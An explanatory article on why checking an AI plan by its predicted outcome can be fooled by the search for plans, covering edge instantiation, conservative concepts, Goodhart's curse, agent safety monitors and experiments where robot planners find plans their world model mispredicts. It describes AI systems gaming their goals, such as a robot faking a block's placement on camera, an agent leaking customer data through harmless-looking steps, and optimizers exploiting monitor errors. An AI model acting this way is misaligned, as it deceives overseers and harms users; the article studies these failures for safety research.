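# Why judging a plan by its predicted outcome depends on a predictor that the search for plans can exploit

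## What an outcome check is and why it needs a prediction

An outcome check is a proposed safeguard for AI systems that make plans. Before the system acts, the check compares what a plan would bring about with outcomes that people already know and approve of, and the plan passes only if the two are alike. The idea comes from a roughly 25-year-old debate about how to set goals for machines that search through far more options than any person could review. Similar but simpler checks now guard AI agents, which are language models that send email, run code and change files for people.

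In this debate, an optimizer is any process that searches many candidate plans and keeps the one that scores best. A plan is a sequence of actions that the optimizer evaluates before anyone carries them out. For example, a car's route finder compares many routes and keeps the quickest before anyone drives. Few people worry about route finders. The concern is with optimizers whose search is powerful and whose score leaves something out.

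### Smiles at the edge

In 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very intelligent machines love people. Engineers would build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more capable machines as what they value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories*, Hibbard replied that a machine that clever would recognize expressions better than people do and would be unlikely to mistake a molecule for a smile.

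Hibbard is right that telling a molecule from a face is easy, but Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on the machine confusing them. Suppose the training examples are smiles, marked positive, and frowns, cats and boats, marked negative. A concept that covers only human smiles fits these examples, and so does one that also covers molecular smiles. The examples include no molecular faces, so they can't determine which concept the machine learns, however well it can tell the two kinds apart. Yudkowsky adds that even a machine that learned exactly the concept of human smiles could wire people's faces into a permanent grin.

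This tendency of strong optimization to satisfy a stated goal through an extreme case that its author did not intend is called edge instantiation. The entry *edge instantiation* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, uses an explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push unconstrained aspects to extreme values. For example, a machine with a fixed stock of matter M can make M/m faces if each face uses an amount m. The goal depends on the number of smiles and not on their size, so the best-scoring plan always uses the smallest m that still counts as a face.

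In the same entry's thought experiments, each patch to the goal rules out one extreme plan but leaves the search free to find another. Suppose someone asks a machine to fill a cauldron, and the score rises with the amount of water. Four buckets would be enough, but 4,000 score higher, so the machine floods the workplace. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, the highest-scoring plan is to build helper machines that move the rest. If the score is all-or-nothing, with full marks at four buckets and no credit beyond that, the machine can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building spares that keep pouring. The entry describes the whole problem as a hypothesis about advanced systems.

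### Checking the steps and checking the outcome

A typicality check accepts only what resembles known, approved examples, rather than listing what a machine must avoid. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, calls this approach conservatism and applies it in two places.

A machine can check a plan's steps or its expected outcome against past examples. To illustrate the first check, the article describes a machine in a computer game that can fly but has only examples of human players running around. A conservative plan for moving a box across the room keeps the machine on the ground, as in the examples. A plan with a step such as taking stars apart for raw material would stand out at once. In the second check, the machine refers the plan to a person before acting if the expected outcome looks unlike past successes, even if every step looked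 fine.

Either version of the check would rule out a plan to fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because no approved plan includes a step for assembling faces out of molecules and no approved outcome resembles a galaxy full of them.

Anyone can check a plan's steps without forecasting anything, because the plan lists them. But the step check isn't enough by itself, because ordinary steps can add up to an extraordinary result. In the smile example, Arbital concedes that a machine restricted to familiar ways of causing smiles might hand out heroin. People have done that before, but the machine could put a whole population on heroin, which would be new.

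*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives an office example. A company asks its AI agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, which is reasonable. It reads customer emails, some containing personal details, and saves what it finds to a working file. It then sends the summary through an external email service, as instructed, with the raw customer data included. A reviewer who looked at one action at a time would probably approve them all, and the data would leak. The paper defines the problem as a run in which every action is safe given its immediate context, but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule.

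They also tried to measure how much a step-by-step reviewer misses. They ran an agent 357 times across 40 simulated office and technical tasks, and tested several monitors on 72 runs they had held back. A language model that judged each action without seeing earlier ones caught 52.6 percent of the runs that ended in a violation and raised false alarms on 38.2 percent of the safe ones. Showing it the three most recent actions raised detection only to 57.9 percent, and false alarms rose too. Their own monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. The monitor then looks up how often runs in that condition go wrong within the next few steps. It caught 94.7 percent of the runs that ended in a violation and raised false alarms on 11.8 percent of the safe ones.

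That margin probably overstates how well the monitor performs. The test's ground-truth labels come from much the same rules that the monitor uses, and those rules are based on tools and files, so they cannot distinguish a cleaned-up email from a raw one. The basic point doesn't depend on the numbers, though. A step check given enough memory to judge the combined effect of the whole run becomes an outcome check.

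### Why the check cannot wait

The most reliable way to learn a plan's outcome is to carry it out. This works well for a plan that rearranges the paragraphs of a draft, because someone can undo a bad result. Some outcomes can't be undone. As Dhodapkar and Pishori put it, "You cannot unleak data or unsend an email." *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful behaviour from a model's internal states, makes the same criticism of verdicts that arrive after a run is over, when the email has already been sent. In the extreme case, where a plan turns the galaxy into molecular smiley faces, nobody would be left to reverse the outcome.

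Some damage is permanent well before it is visible. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up a Python programming project. The instructions did not ask for a separate environment, so the agent might change the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The project then runs, so an inspector waiting for signs of damage would first see what looks like a harmless upgrade. But other services on the machine depend on the old version, and repairing them can mean reinstalling the system.

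Letting a plan begin and stopping it before it causes harm still requires predicting that harm. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can time such a stop, using 1,139 simulated runs. Each run was marked with the turn at which the first sign of danger appears and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor had to interrupt between the two and name the specific risk. The best of the 16 models tested, GPT-4o, did so in 40.74 percent of runs, though none of the 16 is at today's frontier, so the figure may be out of date. On average, the models stopped too late in only 0.44 percent of runs but too early in 46.61 percent, interrupting work before there was any sign of danger.

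The outcome check needs a predictor, a model that takes a plan and returns its expected consequences. When the predictor is learned and used for planning, researchers call it a world model. Chen and colleagues built one for agents that operate computers. For each candidate action, a language model receives the current screen, the action, the task, a set of written safety policies, the last few steps and the current plan. It predicts, in ordinary language, what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the task later on, for instance whether it will create an obstacle that nobody can remove. The model then lists the policies that these consequences would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. Actions that score at or below a threshold may go ahead. If none qualifies, the agent receives the forecast as guidance and proposes another action.

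*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement for far more capable systems, in which a separate AI estimates the probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and a high enough estimate blocks the action. Both designs test for harm, whereas a typicality check tests for unfamiliarity. They depend on the forecast in the same way.

Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6 percent for this approach on two benchmarks, but they class all the attacks in one of the two as short-term risks, so that score is weak evidence about distant consequences. An independent test by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had mixed results. It let predictions block the actions of four language models. On digital office work, all four kept to the safety rules more often, and one of them, Qwen3.5-27B,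 rose from 76.81 to 85.10 on a 100-point scale. On simulated household chores, the share of tasks finished with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three. The office version also processed about six times as much text per task.

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the predictions and found that safety gains could persist. If an agent behaves better even after a corrupted forecast, better behaviour is poor evidence that the forecasts are good, so the predictor needs to be tested separately.

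### The outcome, the forecast and the instruments

An outcome check has to distinguish three things. The true outcome is what the plan would bring about. The predicted outcome is what the predictor returns. The sensor reading is what instruments such as cameras, thermometers or log files would show afterwards. People understandably tend to confuse the last two, because many predictors learn from recorded readings and so forecast only readings.

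In the office email example, the company's only instrument might be its mail log. The predictor would then forecast the email's log entry, and the check would compare that forecast with the log entries of approved emails.

| | True outcome: what leaves the company | Sensor reading: what the log would show | Predicted outcome: the forecast log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | Summary only | Summary only | Summary only |
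| Wrong prediction | Summary and raw customer data | Summary and raw customer data | Summary only |
| Correct prediction of a false reading | Summary and raw customer data | Summary only | Summary only |

The check works from the last column, and the last column is the same in every row. All three plans pass.

When the prediction is wrong, the log would have exposed the leak, but the predictor failed to forecast it. Such errors are already common. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models recorded runs and asked them whether the current action, or one several steps later, would be risky. The models often had respectable accuracy but missed many of the risky cases. When most actions are harmless, a model can score well by calling nearly all of them harmless. The forecasts also grew markedly worse at longer range, where an outcome check has the most to offer over a look at the next step.

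A correct prediction of a false reading is harder to catch. Suppose a log records the text of an email but not its attachments. The predictor can be right about the log while the check has no record of the attachments, and forecasting the log more accurately would not help. The standard example is the SmartVault, a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which the predictor correctly forecasts camera images that show a guarded diamond in place, but the diamond is gone. Arbital has a partial answer, which is to judge whether an outcome is familiar by the causes of the readings instead of the readings themselves. A photograph of a smile held up to the lens can produce the same image as a smiling person, but the causes differ. To tell the two cases apart, the check needs information about the causes, which a predictor that returns only images does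 not supply.

Either gap can arise by accident, as with the log that omits attachments, and researchers have built detectors for both. A common measure of such detectors is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a random case of one kind, such as a false reading, above a random case of the other, such as an accurate reading. Chance gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

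## The burrito example: a familiar outcome that only looks familiar

A typicality check needs a rule for what counts as typical. In the Arbital article on conservatism, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes having the machine learn a concept that is simple and covers as few things as possible.

He explains it with an example in which someone has a concept in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is very simple, but it includes −1 and 9<sup>999</sup>. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" also fits and includes only nine numbers, while "primes from 3 to 19" includes seven. The narrowest concept includes only 3, 5, 13 and 19, but it is useless because a machine that learned it could never accept a new case.

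A conservative concept lies somewhere between that list and the odd numbers, but it's hard to say where. Emma Borhanian, commenting on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a companion page from March 2016, doubted that the primes are simpler than the bare list when there are so few examples to explain. Taylor (2016), a research agenda for advanced machine learning, describes a similar difficulty with a machine that is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make extremely tiny ones, which are cheap to produce. If the concept is too narrow, it may report that it can't make any, because it can't copy one of the 10,000 exactly. Taylor leaves open whether "conservative" picks out a natural category of concepts.

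One way to make the idea precise is to accept only what is unambiguously an instance. KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", roughly works by keeping every hypothesis that still fits the examples, answering only when all the hypotheses agree, and otherwise referring the case to a person. Suppose the hypotheses are the odd numbers, the odd numbers from 3 to 19, and the primes from 3 to 19. The learner would accept 7, which fits all three, and refer 9 to a person, because 9 is odd but not prime. Taylor points out, however, that the guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is correct.

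### A burrito that is safe to eat

Yudkowsky uses the burrito problem as a test case. In it, a task AGI, an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited jobs for its users, has to make an actual burrito that people can safely eat.

The programmers show the machine five burritos and five other things. None of the other things contains botulinum toxin, so the simplest concept that separates the two groups doesn't need to exclude it. If the programmers add a burrito laced with botulinum as a negative example, the machine might still accept one laced with ricin. If they add ricin, it might accept one with radioactive iodine-131, and nobody can be sure the list is complete.

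Conservatism is meant to avoid the need to list every poison. The five good burritos happen not to be poisonous, so a narrow enough concept based on them might exclude poisons that nobody thought to list. But the concept must still be broad enough to include a sixth burrito that differs from the first five in its molecules.

Yudkowsky calls the matching check on a plan's steps conservative planning. Other things being equal, it favours buying ingredients at a shop and cooking them over building microscopic machines that assemble a burrito. When an unusual method has a real advantage, such as fewer side effects than any other plan, the machine can flag the unusual step and ask a person to check it before going ahead.

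### Drawing the boundary around causes

As with the photograph of a smile, a safe burrito and a poisonous one can produce the same camera image. Yudkowsky therefore wants the boundary drawn around the burritos themselves, not their images.

Machines do run into this problem. In a comment on the companion page, Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the SmartVault thought experiment, passed on a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team showed a robot the intended behaviour, which Christiano thought was putting a block into a slot. They trained the robot to recognize success, and then to do whatever it would recognize as success. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was actually far away. Christiano believed the team fixed this by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints. He was unsure of the details of this second-hand story,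 but it illustrates how an unfamiliar cause can produce a familiar image.

Adding a sensor was enough for that robot. Taylor doubts that more elaborate sensors would remain reliable with highly capable systems, and sketches an alternative using a sandwich. People put a real sandwich in a room, and the machine records its model's estimate of the state of the world. It then scores other states by how close they are to that one in a compressed description of the model's state.

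A room that contains a sandwich gives the same current readings as a room with a printed picture of one in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. The readings would differ if someone moved the camera, so a description that predicts future readings well should distinguish the two rooms. But if the machine unplugs its sensors and connects them to a virtual world that shows a sandwich whatever anyone does next, all future readings match too, and the description may fail to distinguish the fake from a real sandwich. Taylor suggests also considering how the state came about, and says the approach needs more work.

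The burrito example shows the drawback of drawing the boundary around causes. A machine has access to causes only through its model. The model infers the causes from readings for the five example burritos, but it has to predict them for the sixth, which doesn't exist yet.

The model can miss a poisonous burrito in at least two ways. It may describe burritos by their shape, weight, temperature and ingredients, with no variable for toxins. A poisonous burrito can then have the same description as a safe one, and no boundary, however narrow, can separate them. Or the model may include toxins but wrongly predict that a certain way of storing the beans produces none. The poisonous burrito then passes even if the boundary is perfectly placed, because the check compares the predicted burrito, rather than the real one, with the approved ones.

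### Christiano's objections

Christiano (2016) doubted that conservative concepts needed separate work. As a first alternative, Christiano suggested using a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and making the thing most likely to be a burrito, instead of the most burrito-like thing. An object that counts as a burrito under only a few of the possible meanings would rank below one that counts under nearly all of them.

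Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that this is equivalent to conservatism. If the negative examples are stale burritos, the object most certain to be a burrito might be fresher than any burrito has ever been. Or the machine might learn how people classify burritos and present them with a weird object whose appearance makes them certain that it's a burrito. He allowed that the method might work if the machine considered enough hypotheses, including that a burrito can be too fresh.

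A few days later, Christiano (2016) asked what defines a burrito. Perhaps the machine has only examples and must generalize from them as people intended, which he felt "hopeless" about. Or perhaps people have a burrito-identifier, a process they can run, and a burrito is whatever that process would accept given enough time. A machine rewarded for satisfying the identifier would then benefit from learning the concept "definitely a burrito", if that concept is easy to learn, and nobody would have to build in conservatism.

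Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a tamper-proof rating machine that catches poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano replied that the judge may only need to be modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If the judge inspects one burrito in a hundred, it can use 50 times the maker's resources on each inspection and increase total resource use by only half. He also wanted the judge to assess each step before the maker takes it, and to examine the maker's computation. He conceded that even a smarter judge can lose, because the maker may come up with a trick that the judge happens not to consider. He called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

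Christiano has a good argument against designing a special learning rule for conservatism if a reliable judge exists. But a judge who assesses steps before anyone takes them still needs a predictor, because there is no burrito yet to test in a laboratory and the judge has to rely on a forecast of how it will turn out.

### A million plans

Yudkowsky worries that if a machine's safety rests on conservatism, which he proposed, a powerful search may find a dangerous case that the conservative concept still allows.

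Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* illustrates the general reasoning with a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are right on average. Yet with these figures, a losing action has the highest estimate about nine times in ten, because estimates that vary more are more likely to be far too high.

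Selection can also make an outcome check fail, even when the predictor is very accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that an optimizer considers 1,000,000 plans. Of these, 10,000 have typical outcomes, and all of them are good and pass the check. The other 990,000 have atypical outcomes and, for simplicity, are all bad. The predictor wrongly classifies one in 10,000 of these bad plans as typical, so 99 of them pass. Only about 1 percent of the 10,099 passing plans are therefore bad, and someone who picked one at random would be fairly safe.

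But the optimizer takes the passing plan with the highest score. Let the scores of typical plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and those of atypical plans one with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The more draws there are from such a distribution, the higher the best of them tends to be. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected best of n draws when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1:

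(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>

This comes to about 3.9 for 10,000 draws and about 2.5 for 99. So the best typical plan scores about 3.9, while the best bad plan scores about 5.5 because bad plans start 3 higher. The optimizer picks a bad plan about 999 times in 1,000, even though the predictor is correct on 99.99 percent of the atypical plans.

A weaker optimizer usually wouldn't show the problem. If it considered only 1,000 plans, it would have about 10 typical ones to choose from and, nine times in ten, no bad plan that passes. Testing it would probably give reassuring results, but we would learn little from them about the stronger optimizer.

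### What might help

Yudkowsky considers two ways to make conservatism safer. The first is to refer plans to a person when the machine predicts unusual outcomes, which he notes has the standard problems of relying on users to check things. It also does little about the 99 bad plans in the example, because the machine predicts that their outcomes will be ordinary and so doesn't refer them.

His other idea is to define "conservative" so that a plan counts as exceptional if it's the only acceptable one with some special property that the search selects for. In the example, a score of 5.5 would mark a plan as exceptional, because typical plans rarely score much above 4. Yudkowsky sees a problem with this too, because any event the machine plans is special in at least one way, which is that the machine planned it.

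A simple cap on the score wouldn't be enough. If the check refuses every plan that scores above 4, bad plans still outnumber typical ones by about 18 to 1 among those that score just under 4. The two are equally common only at a score of about 3.

Searching less hard helps. Taylor describes quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the top 1 percent of possible actions instead of taking the best one. In the example, a random choice from the top 1 percent of passing plans is bad about 62 percent of the time. From the top 10 percent, it's bad about 9 percent of the time, and it can't be much worse than that, because the top 10 percent contains 1,010 plans and only 99 passing plans are bad. But plans from the top 10 percent score about 1.8 on average, against 3.9 for the best plan. Taylor's main reservation is that someone has to define the pool of actions so that a random draw from it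 is safe and a draw from its top 1 percent still achieves the goal.

### When optimization favours the bad plans

If the atypical plans have the same mean as the typical ones, the effect disappears. The best of the 99 bad plans scores about 2.5 and usually loses to the best typical plan, which scores about 3.9. The optimizer picks a bad plan about 1 percent of the time, exactly as often as a random draw would. The table shows what happens when one or two assumptions change at a time. The best typical plan scores about 3.9 in every row.

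| Atypical plans: mean and standard deviation | Share of atypical plans that pass | Bad plans that pass | Best bad score | Chance that the optimizer picks a bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 5.5 | 99.9% |
| 3 and 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 86% |
| 3 and 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 3.0 | 21% |
| 0 and 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 0 and 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 5.0 | 91% |

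A predictor that makes a hundredth as many mistakes still leaves a one-in-five chance of a bad choice when atypical plans tend to score well. The last row shows that the danger can return even when the means are equal, if the scores of atypical plans vary more. The danger depends on whether very high scores are more common among atypical outcomes.

The highest-scoring outcomes are often unusual when the score leaves out something people care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which people value the sum of two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Resources are limited, so 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can't exceed 20. The best balance is about 3.3 of each. An optimizer whose score counts only happiness gives up all the beauty to get about 4.25 of happiness, and a world without beauty is unusual.

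The smiling faces example has the same structure. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* notes that a world of truly happy people would contain more smiles than today's, but perhaps only 10<sup>−30</sup> of the number physically possible. The highest scores are very far from anything typical. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) calls this extremal Goodhart. A measure's most extreme values may come from worlds very unlike the ones in which people saw it work.

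The condition fails when ordinary plans already reach the top of the scale. If the order is for one edible burrito by noon, and the score gives no credit for a cheaper burrito, a faster one, or extra certainty of getting one, a cook's plan scores as well as any other. The score must leave out extra certainty because giving credit for it was the trouble with the cauldron. An extreme outcome can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can't exceed 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the score counts only y. Putting everything into y gives both the highest score and the best result.

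Normal distributions are a strong assumption, since very high values are so rare in them. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models a measured score as the true value plus an independent error. If large errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution, selecting harder on the score keeps producing more true value, but if they are common enough compared with large true values, the gain eventually shrinks to nothing. A reviewer of the post objected that real errors depend on the situation. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but they indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. This objection makes the outcome check look worse, because the check's errors may be concentrated in the strange cases it is meant to catch.

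Even if atypical plans score no better than typical ones, the optimizer can end up with a bad plan by finding the predictor's mistakes directly. So far the example has assumed that these mistakes are scattered at random among the atypical plans. Suppose instead that the optimizer can adjust its plans until they pass, and that one atypical plan in 50 now passes instead of one in 10,000. Then 19,800 bad plans pass, along with 10,000 good ones. If they all score equally, the optimizer picks a bad plan about two times in three.

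This can happen when the search gets feedback from the check and has many details of a plan to vary. Taylor notes, for example, that searching for the inputs an image classifier accepts most confidently tends to turn up odd ones that it misclassifies, and that training the classifier on those leaves others to find. The risk is much smaller if the plans come from a source that gets no feedback from the check, such as a book of recipes, and each plan gets one try. The guardrail that Chen and colleagues built for computer agents does give feedback, but a few retries are only a weak search. Some robot planners revise their actions many times against a learned world model, and researchers have found them choosing plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

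## Robot planners that find plans their world model misjudges

The example with a million plans assumed an error rate for the predictor. With simulated robots, researchers can measure the errors by carrying out every plan, including the bad ones, and comparing each result with the prediction. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) did this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, using world models that other teams had released. They found that searching longer often replaced a working plan with one that failed, because the model predicted that the failing plan would do even better. Checking whether the predicted outcomes were typical identified the failing plans no better than chance.

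The title refers to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized until a model gets them wrong. Tian and colleagues adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. Planning with a world model is a similar search, which adjusts actions until the model predicts that they will achieve a goal. An adversarial plan is one that the model predicts will succeed but fails when the robot executes it.

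### How the planner searches

A latent world model predicts how a robot's actions change the latent state, a set of numbers that an encoder produces from a camera image, rather than predicting the next image itself. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training, which uses recordings of an image, an action and the next image. Training adjusts the model until its predicted state is close to the encoding of the real next image. To forecast a whole plan, the model starts each prediction from the previous one, so errors can build up.

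Tian and colleagues looked most closely at models that predict one state for each block of five actions. A plan has five blocks, or 25 actions. The user supplies the goal as an image, and a plan's predicted cost is the distance between its last predicted state and the encoded goal image. In effect, the planner looks for the plan whose predicted outcome most resembles one approved example.

The search uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). In the first round, the planner draws 300 action sequences at random from a normal distribution. The world model predicts where each one leads, and the planner ranks them by predicted cost and keeps the best 30. It then draws the next 300 sequences from a distribution with the mean and spread of those 30. After 30 rounds, the planner has evaluated 9,000 sequences without executing any of them, and it returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan.

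A sequence can rank among the best 30 because it really leads to the goal, or because the model predicts a better outcome than the sequence would produce. Each round samples near the previous round's best sequences, so one such error can lead the search to try more sequences like the misjudged one.

### Longer search, worse plans

Tian and colleagues left the planner unchanged, but after each of the 30 rounds they executed its current plan in the simulator, always from the original starting position. They tested three tasks. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, and in Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target. They used the world model DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems, and the world model LeWM on 200 TwoRoom problems and 200 Cube problems.

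On Wall, the share of problems solved rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. In one problem, the plan after 10 rounds reached the goal. The model predicted that the plan after 30 rounds would reach it too, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

The decline was much smaller on the other tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom. On all three tasks, the search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200. Widening the search from 300 to 900 sequences per round also produced no significant gain, with success at 0.45 on Wall, 0.59 on Cube and 0.76 on TwoRoom.

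A planner of this kind can also fail when every prediction is right, because distance to the goal image can be a poor measure of progress. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, give an example from a deceptive navigation task, where the best planning score of this general type reached 26.5 percent and a planner that used waypoints reached between 78.8 and 92.7 percent. But a poor measure of progress can't explain the pattern on Wall. Tian and colleagues also computed the true cost there by applying the planner's formula to the image the simulator actually reached. After round 11, the true cost rose while the predicted cost fell. Both costs use the same formula, so the growing gap between them comes from the predictions.

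They also measured the change inside the search by executing 50 candidates from a single round. At round 10 on Wall, an average of 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 this had fallen to 44 percent, so the planner was choosing between candidates mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

### How often a planner loses a working plan

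To compare planners, Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate. Among the problems that a planner's plan solves in at least one round, it is the percentage that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plans failed 64 of them, a rate of 52 percent.

They computed the rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. These include a third world model (JEPA-WM), three more tasks (PushT, PointMaze and Reacher) and a second planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control). MPPI samples sequences much as CEM does but gives better-scoring ones more weight.

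| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
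| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven of the thirteen lose between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lose at most 8 percent. The seven include both planners and all three world models.

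The rate probably overstates the damage somewhat. A problem counts as solved if any round's plan solves it, so a plan close to the threshold for success can pass once by luck and fail at the end. On Cube, CEM solved 152 problems at some point and lost 25 of them, finishing with 127, but it never solved more than about 136 in any single round. The drop on Wall is too large to explain this way.

The low rates at the bottom of the table help explain why an earlier study viewed CEM more favourably. Agrawal and colleagues compared CEM with gradient-based planning, which uses the model's own derivatives to adjust the actions. On 50 PointMaze problems, the gradient-based planner lowered its predicted cost without getting closer to the goal in the simulator. CEM showed almost no such gap between prediction and simulation, so they concluded that it appears more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues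 also found that CEM lost none of its solved problems on PointMaze with DINO-WM. With the same kind of world model, it lost half of its solved problems on Wall, so its robustness seems to depend on the task.

### Failing plans with ordinary endings

If failing plans had unusual predicted outcomes, a typicality check could reject them. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. Each later plan for these problems either still works or has become adversarial. They scored every plan and used AUROC to measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

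| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost (distance from the goal image) | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest single action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The second row is almost purely a typicality check on the predicted outcome. It measures the distance from the plan's predicted final state to the closest state in the training data. Its scores of 0.47 and 0.46 are no better than chance. The predicted final states of failing plans were very slightly closer to the training data than those of working plans, but a difference that small probably means nothing.

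The check fails because the predicted ends of failing plans do resemble the training data. All but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95 percent of those on Cube, had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image is. This happens because the goal is an ordinary image of the task, and the planner keeps only plans whose predicted end is close to it. After 30 rounds of this selection, a plan with an odd-looking predicted end is very unlikely to remain, regardless of what would happen in the simulator.

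The first row shows much the same result for a check that compares the predicted outcome directly with the approved one. Working and failing plans are both predicted to end near the goal, so they can't be told apart by how closely their predicted outcomes resemble it. The third row is a little better on Cube, but its result is inflated because the best of several scores was picked for each model after the results were known.

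These experiments show that a familiar predicted outcome is poor evidence that the prediction is right. But a failed plan here only misses the goal, and its true outcome is ordinary, such as an agent standing on the wrong side of a wall. The experiments don't test plans whose true outcomes are bizarre or dangerous, like a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces. A check could do better on those plans if the predictor's errors left some trace of the strangeness in the forecast. Nothing in these experiments suggests that they would, since the search would still tend to favor plans whose forecasts lack such traces.

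The measures in the last two rows score the plan's actions instead of its outcome, and they work somewhat better on Wall, where failing plans often contain unusually large actions. To remedy this, Tian and colleagues tried limiting every sampled action to the range found in the training data. On Wall, the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 37 percent and success rose from 0.39 to 0.52. On TwoRoom, the adversarial rate fell from 7 to 1 percent, but success also fell, from 0.77 to 0.70.

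On Cube, the limit left the adversarial rate at 16 percent and lowered success from 0.64 to 0.61. Without the limit, only 3 percent of the actions there were outside the range. The failing plans combine familiar actions in a way that the model mispredicts, much as the office agent leaked customer data through steps that were each reasonable.

### The error behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored position labels. The model learned both, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the agent's position. The adversarial plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

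Fine-tuning the model on positions corrected with the simulator cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 5 percent and raised success from 0.39 to 0.82. Extra training alone can't explain the gain, because on 50 problems the same fine-tuning reached a success rate of 0.84 with corrected labels and only 0.42 with the original ones.

The labelling mistake can be fixed, but the usual test of a predictor, its error on validation data, didn't reveal it. That error was normal, and the mistake became visible only when a planner searched for plans that benefited from it. Bad labels on Wall also can't explain LeWM's adversarial rates on the other tasks, which are 47 percent on Reacher and 16 or 17 percent on Cube.

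In TwoRoom, the researchers recomputed some of the released model's internal statistics, which cut its validation error from 0.066 to 0.012. CEM's adversarial rate nevertheless rose from 7 to 10 percent. That is a difference of only a few problems, too few to conclude that better models are easier to exploit. But it does suggest that making a model more accurate on ordinary data needn't make a planner safer.

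### Reading the actions back

A plan, unlike the image of a false cat, can be checked against its own actions, which should match the changes that the model predicts. Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) had already used this idea in *ACID*. They objected that the standard cost judges a plan only by how close its predicted end state is to the goal, and ignores whether the robot could get there. In their method, a second network infers the action between two consecutive predicted states. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones.

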